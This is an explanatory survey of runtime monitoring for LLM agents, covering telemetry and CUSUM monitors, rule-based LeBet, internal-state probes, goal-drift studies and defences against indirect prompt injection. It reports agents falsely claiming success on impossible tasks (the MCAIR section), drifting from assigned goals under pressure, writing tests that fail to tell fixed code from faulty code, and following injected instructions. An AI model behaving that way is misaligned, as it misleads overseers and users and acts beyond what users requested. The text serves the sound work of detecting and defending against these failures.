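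Asking an agent for more thorough checks can produce many more false alarms. When Cao and colleagues asked Codex for a separate Seaquest monitor after it had finished the program, the monitor missed 25% of failures and raised false alarms on about 1% of unchanged episodes. When they told it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitor missed no failures but raised alarms on 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Telling it to keep only ranges that held up on fresh normal episodes lowered this only to 99.6%. Codex had tested each monitor on a few normal episodes without an alarm, but with so many ranges, almost every new episode has a value outside at least one of them.

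### Trying a check on known cases

A new check should flag a known failure and pass sound runs. Coding agents often don't confirm even that their checks flag the failure. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, took the tests that agents had run while fixing bugs and reran them on the original, faulty code. Of the passing results they could compare, 46% did not distinguish fixed code from faulty code. For example, a test for a bug in how dates appear in different countries might confirm only that the output is text, which was true before the fix.

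In nearly a quarter of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its fix with no better evidence than this. Telling the agent when its test also passed on the faulty code reduced such submissions by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder about evidence. It didn't measurably increase the number of bugs fixed.

An agent's checks should be tested on correct work as well as on known failures. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agent-written tests on thousands of correct and incorrect code changes. The tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect changes, the highest rate of any system, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. One of its tests required an error message for an empty setting, which the task had not mentioned. Lu and colleagues had removed the easier tasks, so these rates are probably worse than in everyday work.

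Practice on known failures doesn't guarantee that a check will catch new ones. Cao and colleagues gave a third group writing checks for Seaquest the extra paragraph and a tool for trying their checks under five sample changes. Under new changes, their checks missed 17% of failures, no better than the 6% for authors without the tool. In a separate test, monitors written on request missed 28% of failures without recordings of a program failing and 19% with them. If three sessions that crashed are counted as monitors that never raise an alarm, the 19% becomes 24%, and the improvement could be due to chance.

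### What a timely call is worth

A missed failure does the most harm when the agent could have fixed it. Cao and colleagues called Codex back to repair every failure, whether or not an alarm had gone off, and told it nothing about the change. Of the failures that raised no alarm, including those in programs without checks, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. The repaired Seaquest programs rose from 5% to 81% of their original performance. The Seaquest figures exclude one change under which none of the unrepaired programs completed a full rescue.

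Cao and colleagues then combined the recorded episodes and repairs into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed just before day 4. An alarm could call the agent once, at the end of the day, and the repaired program took over the next morning. They measured a deployment's value as its total task success divided by what the original program would have achieved without a change. The Seaquest and autoscaling programs in the table all used the original instructions.

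| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Autoscaling | AppWorld, original instructions | AppWorld, extra paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The three good days before the change contribute 0.30, which is nearly all the value of a deployment that nobody repairs. In AppWorld, a perfectly timed call loses only day 4 and leaves 0.90, and the informed programs' own checks also reached 0.90. In Seaquest, waiting one day after the general monitor's alarm to make the call lowered the value by 0.05, and waiting three days lowered it by 0.21.

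Better repairs couldn't make up for missed alarms. With the original checks, perfect repairs would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in autoscaling, while replacing those checks with the general monitor added 0.35 and 0.28. The general monitor added less than 0.1 for two open-weight models, whose autoscaling repairs rarely succeeded.

The one-call limit exaggerates the difference in Seaquest. In 24 of the 61 failing deployments, the program's checks used up the call on a false alarm before anything had changed. If false alarms didn't count toward the limit, the value with the program's checks would rise from 0.46 to 0.60, still well below 0.81.

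Calls also take time and money. In autoscaling, Cao and colleagues could include deployments in which the program kept working after the change. With these included, the general monitor called the agent in 83% of deployments, and the program's own checks did so in 42%. With free calls, the value was 0.89 for the general monitor and 0.74 for the program's own checks. If each call cost as much as one day of normal work, the values would be 0.81 and 0.70. The general monitor would keep its lead until a call cost 3.7 days of work.

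An observer did worse than the general monitor on the same task. Cao and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model, summaries of ten normal days and asked it after each new day whether the service had changed. In 57% of the failing deployments of Codex's programs, it answered yes before any change occurred, wasting its only call. Its value was 0.55, which was 0.28 below the general monitor's on the same deployments. GLM-5.2 ran without extended reasoning, so an observer that reasoned for longer might have done better.

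## Training a monitor on records of past runs

The general monitor in Cao and colleagues' experiment was trained only on ordinary episodes and was given no information about divers or servers. Builders who use a learned monitor like this don't have to foresee each way a run can fail, but they need suitable records to train it on.

Some monitors learn only from healthy runs and raise an alarm when a new run looks unusual. They can catch a kind of failure that has never happened before, but they can also raise false alarms over harmless changes. They still need some labelling, since someone has to check that the recorded runs were healthy. Other monitors learn from runs labelled as successes or failures and estimate how the current run will end. These can learn to ignore harmless oddities, but someone has to collect and label enough failures, and they may miss a new kind of failure that is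 unlike anything in the records.

### Measuring surprise

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs. After each step, the harness passes it 43 numbers, called telemetry. Of these, 32 summarise the step's text, four describe how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote, and the rest describe the action's type, how long it took, how much output it produced and whether it caused an error.

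A small neural network takes the telemetry so far and predicts the numbers for the next step. Most of its connections are random and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer and takes 1.7 seconds. The monitor then computes a surprise score, which measures how large the prediction error is relative to the usual error in healthy runs.

One surprising step proves little, because healthy runs contain surprises too. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, using a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

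S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the standardised surprise at step t, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. The total can't fall below zero, so a long calm stretch doesn't build up a negative total that would hide a later failure. The table uses invented numbers for an airline agent, with k = 0.5 and an alarm when the total reaches 3.

| Step | Action | Surprise z | Calculation | Total S |
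|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Looks it up again | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Reads the fare rules | 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Looks up the booking again | 1.9 | 0.8 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | Looks up the booking again | 1.6 | 2.2 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 3.3 |

The alarm goes off at step 5, although no single surprise exceeded 1.9. With k = 1, the total would have reached only 1.5 and the monitor would not have raised an alarm. A larger allowance prevents false alarms but delays detection or misses slow failures.

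Dubey keeps separate totals for the text, uncertainty and action data and uses the largest, because a change that affected only the four uncertainty numbers would disappear in an average over all 43. The monitor scores a second set of healthy runs, takes the highest total from each, and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of those totals, such as 5%, exceed it. In a simulation, keeping separate totals mattered more than the choice of network, and a conventional network did better than Dubey's when both used them.

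### What the monitor caught

Dubey tested monitors on 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. Dubey says in the introduction that 770 of these runs used real tools, but says in a later section that all of them did. Dubey caused most of the failures by interfering with a run at a known step, which makes it possible to measure how quickly the monitor reacts. The table gives the range of detection rates across nine collections of runs, not all of which contained every type of failure.

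| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Goal drift | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data in a tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

The monitor was best at detecting failures that change how the agent behaves. It detected content failures less often, because an agent that receives the wrong document, for example, may read it and write a fluent answer just as it would with the right one, so the telemetry looks normal. Dubey added nine measurements of content, including whether a retrieved document is related to the query. Detection of content failures rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of behavioural failures rose from 74% to 79%. None of these measurements can expose a wrong but plausible number, because that requires checking it against an outside reference.

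The running total also takes time to grow. When a run ended within three steps of the injected failure, the monitor's detection rate was only 9 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor that judged each step by itself. When at least nine steps remained after the failure, it was 40 points higher.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged some of the runs, detecting 55% of failures and wrongly flagging 5% of sound runs. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same collection, so a builder could use both to catch failures that either one alone would miss.

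Ordinary code did better than the monitor on tasks that ended with a total. Dubey's code recomputed the total from the agent's tool results and compared it with the total the agent reported. This caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 sound runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 (17%). When the code also checked that the agent had made every tool call the task required, it caught 96% of failures.

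Dubey wrote these checks after looking at the failures, which gave them an unfair advantage on those runs. But they did nearly as well on 120 new runs, catching 54% of failures from the totals alone and 93% with the check for required calls. They again raised no false alarms, this time in 64 sound runs. With only 127 sound runs across both sets, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. The checks also depend on knowing which calls a task needs and having a total to recompute, which many tasks don't offer.

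The monitor may do worse in ordinary use than it did on the injected failures. Of 30 runs without interference, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a five-line check for an empty ending caught them all. The monitor caught one of three answers with invented counts. Its AUROC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it generally scored failed runs as less suspicious than successful ones. Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, and this is one author's work with small models, but the results are a reason to doubt that a monitor will catch natural failures just because it catches injected ones.

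### Why each deployment needs its own calibration

A monitor trained on one agent's runs may be useless for another agent. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks with the same tools, its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. It flagged Llama's normal behaviour because that behaviour differed from Qwen's. The method did work on Llama after recalibration on healthy Llama runs, which raised the AUROC to 0.885.

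A monitor's accuracy can also depend on whom the agent is talking to. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, fitted monitors to successful customer-service runs from *τ-bench*. One monitor measured how far a run's text was from the text of successful runs. With the same agent, its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did. An airline could have a similar problem if its refund agent began serving customers who write differently from those in the recorded runs.

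A monitor can have a good AUROC on runs from a new source even if its alarm threshold no longer works there. Dubey also tried the monitor on 1,882 runs collected for another project. The AUROC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of sound runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would have caught. Part of the problem was that 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the decisive error.

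Recalibration takes little computing time, but it needs new healthy runs with the same model, tools and settings. Dubey requires at least 15, while results in Naagarajan and Streif's tests remained stable with as few as five. But small samples are riskier for setting the threshold than for learning the normal range. If a builder has 20 healthy runs and accepts false alarms on 5% of them, the threshold depends on the one or two most unusual runs.

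### Learning from labelled outcomes

A monitor that learns from outcomes must give guidance partway through a run, even though each recorded outcome describes a whole run. *Dream2Discern* (2026) describes a common method in which the builder cuts off each recorded run at every step, labels each partial run with the eventual outcome, and trains the monitor to predict that label from the steps so far.

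This method labels the opening steps of every failed run as failing, even if the agent made its first mistake at step 40. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected and labeling only what follows as failing. Of two related systems, PrefixGuard learns from final outcomes, while AgentForesight looks for the decisive error. According to Dubey, PrefixGuard monitors a run without calling a language model, and AgentForesight uses a 7-billion-parameter model to audit every step.

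Even a monitor trained on good labels can't predict an outcome before there is any sign of it. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) therefore lets a run continue unless the estimated probability of success or failure passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the predictor was somewhat overconfident: its confidence in each early verdict was above 80%, but only 74% to 77% of them were right. An operator who wants at least 80% of early stops to be right would have to set the threshold above 0.8.

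### Rules that bet on failure

LeBet, the method in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), produces a monitor that people can read. It starts with simple conditions on the run so far, such as "the current tool call failed" or "the agent has already tried this action". Each rule combines one or more conditions and fires when all of them hold. The monitor fires at any step where at least one rule fires.

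A successful run may also contain a failed call or a repeated action, so one firing shouldn't stop it. LeBet treats each step as a bet that the run is failing. It starts with evidence of 1 and updates it as follows:

E_t = E_(t−1) × e^(λX_t) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ)

X_t is 1 if the monitor fires at step t and 0 otherwise. The reference rate p₀ is the share of steps on which the monitor may fire without the run looking suspicious. The stake λ determines how much each step changes the evidence.

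Suppose p₀ is 0.2, λ is ln 3 and the alarm level is 10. The denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so a firing multiplies the evidence by 3/1.4, or about 2.14, and a silent step multiplies it by 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Three firings in a row bring the evidence to 9.84, just short of an alarm, and a fourth brings it to about 21. If a silent step follows the second firing, the evidence drops from 4.59 to 3.28, and two more firings raise it to 7.03 and then 15.06, so the alarm comes one step later. Over a long run, the evidence grows only if the monitor fires on more than about 31% of steps.

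The multipliers make the bet fair when the monitor has exactly a 20% chance of firing, because 0.2 × 3/1.4 + 0.8 × 1/1.4 = 1. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten. Likewise, if the monitor's chance of firing at each step of a successful run never exceeds 20%, whatever happened earlier, the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most 10%, even though LeBet checks the evidence after every step. A monitor that ran an ordinary statistical test at each step would raise more false alarms the longer the run lasted.

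Nobody knows the true firing rate in advance, so LeBet has to learn the rules and the reference rate from past runs. Chen and colleagues account for this when they prove limits on false alarms and missed failures, under two main assumptions. The next run must resemble the recorded runs with the same outcome, as if all of them had been shuffled together. The learning procedure must also be stable, meaning that swapping some training runs for others rarely has much effect on how often the learned rules fire. Changing the agent's model could break the first assumption, just as it disrupted Dubey's monitor.

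### LeBet on real coding tasks

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from real software projects, with Ministral 3 8B as the agent. They used 180 recorded runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. A language model proposed conditions, which the team expanded to 5,356 by varying the numbers and adding their opposites. The team then searched for a combination that fired much more often in failed runs than in successful ones by repeatedly adding or removing rules and conditions.

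The search could disregard up to 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures, so it was designed to catch only a minority of failures. The winning combination fired on at most 68% of steps in nearly all the successful training runs, and on at least 88% of steps in about 40% of the failed ones. Chen and colleagues used the midpoint, 78%, as the reference rate and set the alarm level at 100. With the stake they chose, each firing multiplies the evidence by 1.066, so even a monitor that fires at every step needs 73 steps to raise an alarm.

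| 120 evaluation runs | Stopped | Allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 29 | 69 |
| Would have succeeded | 3 | 19 |

LeBet saved 34.5% of the tokens. It missed about 70% of the failures and stopped 3 of the 22 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. The share of finished runs that solved their task rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. With so few successes, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%, and chance could explain why LeBet stopped a larger share of failures than of successes.

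The small sample also weakens the guarantee. With the 34 successful runs in the training data, the simplified version of Chen and colleagues' formula gives a false-alarm limit of about 34% at 90% confidence, even if the rules are perfectly stable. The exact version would give a somewhat lower limit, but an operator would need many more successful runs for the guarantee to be useful.

The final monitor has seven rules that people can read, but not all of them are easy to interpret. One fires when at least eight repeated actions have failed in the last 50 steps, which suggests that the agent is stuck. Another fires when the agent has made *few* repeated actions early in the run. That rule may have helped to separate the training runs, but it doesn't describe an obvious problem.

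Two of the stopped runs show the consequences. In one, which would have failed, the agent kept trying to edit text that wasn't in the file. In the other, which would have succeeded, the agent made the needed change at step 19 and then went on testing. The monitor fired at every step of both runs until it stopped them at step 73, with exactly the same evidence against each.

### Run length and task difficulty

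LeBet can't stop a run before step 50, and Chen and colleagues compare it only with letting every run finish. A simple step limit would also save tokens, and it might do so without stopping more runs that would have succeeded than LeBet does. Any learned monitor should have to perform better than a simple rule like this.

For the Llama agent in Naagarajan and Streif's main test, the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716. Two monitors from earlier research scored lower: one that looked for cycles had 0.670, and one that looked for unusual sequences of actions had 0.619. Longer runs aren't always more likely to fail, though. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter.

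Signals other than the length of a run can also help predict failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) predicted failures of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with an AUROC of 0.659 from length alone and 0.790 from the pattern of actions. In 44% of the failures, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits, and the runs lasted about 99 steps. In the other 56%, it submitted a wrong solution after about 29 steps, so a limit of 50 steps would not prevent these failures.

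A monitor can also appear accurate by recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks 100 times each, failing 90 attempts at the hard task and 10 at the easy one. A monitor that gives every attempt at the hard task the same high score, and every attempt at the easy one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't tell which ten attempts at the hard task will succeed, so stopping every run it flags would stop those too. Builders can detect this problem by running the same task several times and comparing the scores of its successful and failed runs.

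### Reading the model's internal states

All the monitors described so far use what the agent does and writes. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can also record its internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these just before each of the agent's actions. They calculated the average and spread of each number over successful runs, then measured how far each step of a new run was from the average. The most unusual step determined the run's score.

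In the main test of 660 runs, 64 of them successful, this gave an AUROC of 0.787, better than step count or any text-based method. A language-model judge scored 0.433. Part of the internal signal reflected run length, and correcting for it lowered the AUROC to 0.679. In a smaller set that excluded every run with a tool error, the AUROC was 0.624, which is the relevant figure for failures without any visible sign.

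In the same study, Naagarajan and Streif also tested how much failure labels help. They combined the internal score with a text score and a check for tool errors. Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.859, and weights tuned on labelled failures gave 0.862. A classifier trained on labelled internal states did worse than the simple distance from successful runs. The classifier had only 64 successes to learn from, so labels might help more in a larger collection. For a builder with few records, though, collecting reliable successes seems a better use of time than labelling failures.

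The AUROC also overstates how useful the monitor would be where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that if the monitor raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using the monitor's scores to decide which runs people should review first.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) use labelled internal states to detect when an agent is about to claim a success that its work doesn't support. They gave three open models some tasks that they could complete and others that the environment made impossible, for instance because a file was unreadable. People then marked whether the final reports claimed success. Of the 3,210 runs, 940 contained false claims.

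The MCAIR monitor combines the internal states from the first step, the last few steps and the current step, and uses a simple statistical model to estimate the risk of a false claim. On new tasks it reached an AUROC between 0.909 and 0.934, compared with 0.825 to 0.844 for the best language-model judge for each agent. Its risk scores were already higher on average during runs that ended in false claims, so the harness could act before the agent wrote its report.

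When the risk passed a threshold, the harness prompted the agent to compare its claims with the evidence. Across two models and three prompts, the average share of runs with false claims fell from 57% to 16%. Prompting the agents to be honest also helped, and adding MCAIR reduced false claims further, from 38% to 14% for one model and from 33% to 10% for the other. The agents reported their failures more honestly, but this doesn't show that they completed more tasks.

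All the false claims in Xu and colleagues' data came from impossible tasks, and many of the honest reports came from tasks that worked normally. The monitor could therefore score well above chance partly by recognising that something had blocked the agent. It might do worse on an agent that had every tool it needed and still overlooked part of the job. MCAIR also requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of commercial models such as GPT or Claude don't have. They can more practically use a monitor based on telemetry or text.

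### Monitors that keep learning

The monitors tested by Dubey, by Chen and colleagues, by Naagarajan and Streif, and by Xu and colleagues all stop learning once they are deployed. LeBet updates its evidence during a run, but its rules, reference rate and stake stay fixed. Dubey's monitor likewise updates its running total but not its definition of normal behaviour. Someone therefore has to recalibrate the monitor when the agent or its environment changes.

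If a monitor automatically updates its normal range from recent runs, failures it misses can become part of that range. For example, a monitor might track tool errors and recalculate its range each week from runs that raised no alarm. At first, runs average two errors and the alarm goes off above five. Then a booking tool starts to fail intermittently, and runs average four errors. Most of these runs raise no alarm, so the next update moves the threshold to seven. If the tool gets worse and runs average six errors, most still raise no alarm, although the original threshold would have caught many of them.

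Leaving out the runs that raised an alarm doesn't remove the failures the monitor missed, and those are the ones that distort its training. The monitor may still work with some of them in its records. Naagarajan and Streif found that distance in internal states remained useful when about 30% of the calibration runs were unlabelled failures. But they tested a fixed mixture, and each update to a monitor can add more failures.

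When a monitor stops a run in live use, nobody sees whether that run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues had recorded every run to the end, so they could tell that LeBet would have stopped three runs that succeeded. If LeBet were retrained only on finished runs from live use, its training data would leave out false alarms like these, and it might become more likely to stop similar runs.

An operator can limit both problems by updating the monitor only with runs whose success has been independently confirmed, for example by checking that a refund appears in the bank's records. Letting a small random share of flagged runs continue, where that is safe, would reveal some false alarms. The operator should also keep a set of known failures and test each updated monitor on it before replacing the old one. In the tool-error example, a saved run with six errors would show that the new threshold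 misses a failure that the original one caught.

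## Detecting drift and injected instructions

An agent can pursue the wrong objective even when its tool calls succeed and each step follows from the last. The run looks productive to anyone who doesn't compare it with the original request.

An agent can drift from its objective during a long run because the original instruction loses influence as other material fills the context. An intermediate aim can also replace the final one, as when an airline agent looks up other flights to work out a refund and then keeps looking for better flights. The agent may also follow instructions that an outsider has placed in a web page, email or document, and do something the user never requested. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unlike goal drift, injection involves an attacker, who can revise the text after a failed attempt.

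### Drift in a trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, set one goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Some of the available stocks served that goal, and the others served a rival goal, such as profit. The researchers could therefore tell which goal the agent was pursuing from its trades, without relying on what it said about itself.

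In one setup, the agent received news of competitors' success and emails from stakeholders who disliked the fund's strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. In another, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent had to check the fund's size and notice when to switch.

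Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or temporary goal. Their score for drift through actions is

drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, *b* marks the baseline and *e* the run under test. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how much more of the final portfolio remains in the wrong stocks than in the baseline. An agent that ends with 35% in high-emission stocks, against 5% in its baseline, scores 0.3. Negative scores count as zero.

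When the prompt stated the goal plainly, all four models drifted under pressure. Their scores for drift through actions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most with the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. A more emphatic prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated this drift.

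Emphasizing the goal wasn't enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet adhered almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Claude's drift through actions was zero in all 240 goal-switching runs, although it sometimes left a few high-emission stocks unsold. In general, the models drifted more through inaction than through action.

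Arike and colleagues also tested whether distance from the original instruction caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

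### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B,

where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and B is the total budget. With $7 million of a $10 million budget in the right stocks and $3 million in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to zero. A score of this kind suits a runtime check, which has to establish where the agent is now.

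All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues used an even more explicit prompt than Arike's emphatic one, so the result doesn't show that these models would keep to a loosely worded goal.

They then gave the same models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted for 30 quarters, and had them continue it for another ten. The system prompt still stated the profit goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed extended reasoning, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it.

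In a harder version, the inherited record included a 32-quarter temporary phase, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models usually put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

An agent's record of its earlier actions can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

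Every model in the pressure test inherited the same recorded run, so peculiarities of that run may have influenced the results. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after inheriting a record produced under pressure. The assigned goal there was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to put the sickest first. A model that departs from such a goal may be acting on values from its training rather than losing track of its instructions.

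### Why the agent's history is a poor guide

An agent that audits itself starts from the same record that may have caused the drift. If the record shows 30 quarters of buying low-emission stocks, another such purchase looks consistent, even if the assigned goal is profit. Neither trading study tested a self-audit, but their results are a reason not to rely on one alone. The results also suggest a risk in ordinary handovers. If a harness passes a long run from a cheap model to a stronger one, for example, the stronger model may continue the drift instead of correcting it.

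Asking the agent to state its goal is an easy way to catch some of these cases. At the end of Arike and colleagues' hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Both models' answers matched their behaviour. However, some of Menon and colleagues' models would have passed this check, because they knew the right goal but still held the wrong stocks.

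A check on the current state would catch them. Code can calculate what share of the portfolio is in the wrong stocks without reading the agent's reasoning. For an airline agent, it could list every booking changed during the run and compare them with the bookings the customer mentioned. Where code can't make the comparison, an observer can start with a fresh context that contains the objective and the current state, but not the long history.

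Gradual drift is probably harder to catch than the drift in Dubey's experiments, where a judge and a telemetry monitor both detected most cases that began at a known step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift can emerge from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted much work. It proposes a separate steering agent, trained by reinforcement learning to detect and correct drift during the run.

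### Comparing each action with the user's request

An injected instruction often leads to an action unrelated to the user's request. Builders can therefore look for actions that don't serve the request, without having to recognise every kind of malicious text.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, developed an early check of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from each new message. Those from the user go on a list of user tasks.
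2. For any other instruction, and for each tool call the agent proposes, the model scores the contribution to each user task from 0 to 1.
3. Code adds up the scores. A total of zero means that the instruction or call serves none of the user's tasks.
4. Task Shield blocks a tool call that fails and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If the failing instruction came from a tool result, the agent receives the result with a warning.

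Suppose a user wants to book a meeting room. Looking up free rooms scores well because it is a necessary step, even though it books nothing. Posting the meeting details on social media scores zero.

The zero threshold makes the check lenient, which is necessary for agents to take indirect routes. The list of user tasks can also become outdated, because the published algorithm adds tasks but never removes any. If a customer asks for a cancellation and then changes their mind, the first request stays on the list and could still justify the cancellation.

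LlamaFirewall, an open-source security system from Meta, includes a similar check called AlignmentCheck (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). A separate model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and its latest action, then decides whether that action serves an unintended goal. In one recorded run, the user wanted feedback sent to the owners of two websites. The checker let the agent open the first site but raised an alarm when the agent opened a site the user hadn't mentioned.

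The checker is instructed to judge only the latest action and to allow it when in doubt. This limits false alarms over intermediate steps but makes the check poorly suited to catching gradual drift. For example, an agent that drifts by failing to sell a stock may take no suspicious action for the checker to judge.

### How well the two checks worked

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel planning and workplace chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which a tool result contains an injected instruction. Attack success is the share of those cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The table covers the benchmark's "important instructions" attack, the most effective of the three that Jia and colleagues tried. The task success figures come from runs without an attack.

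| Check and agent | Attack success, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
| Task Shield, GPT-4o mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 68.0% → 68.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, ten models | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with PromptGuard 2, ten models | 17.6% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans incoming text for known attack phrasing. Used alone, it lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks.

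Task Shield reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 300 to 13. GPT-4o also completed four more of the 97 ordinary tasks with Task Shield, but it attempted each task only once, so the difference could easily be chance. The gain was larger during attacks, when GPT-4o completed the user's task in 69.8% of runs with Task Shield and 50.1% without it, partly because the feedback let the agent return to its work. Just repeating the user's request to GPT-4o brought ordinary task success to 84.5%, higher than with Task Shield, but attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

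Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and counted an attack as stopped if the checker raised an alarm at any point. An alarm raised after the damage would have counted. The replay also couldn't show whether an agent would have gone on to finish the user's task.

The published figures imply that AlignmentCheck missed about 16% of the attacks that had succeeded and raised false alarms on about 10% of the successful ordinary runs. On Meta's test of 300 attacked and 300 ordinary scenarios, it missed a similar share of attacks but raised false alarms on only 2.5% of ordinary cases. If an operator's agents completed 1,000 successful ordinary runs a day, they would be interrupted needlessly about 100 times at the first rate and 25 times at the second, so the operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own tasks.

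AlignmentCheck performed best with Llama 4 Maverick as the checking model. Several much smaller Llama models blocked attacks but severely reduced success on ordinary tasks. Using a large model after every action takes time. The two checks in the website example took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

### Harder tests in 2026

Some instructions in tool results are legitimate. For example, a user might ask an agent to complete everything on a to-do list that includes paying the electricity bill. A check that treated every instruction in a tool result as hostile would prevent the agent from doing such tasks.

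*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences against injected instructions with 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases. The agent has to change its plan as it learns more, and some third-party instructions are helpful. Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

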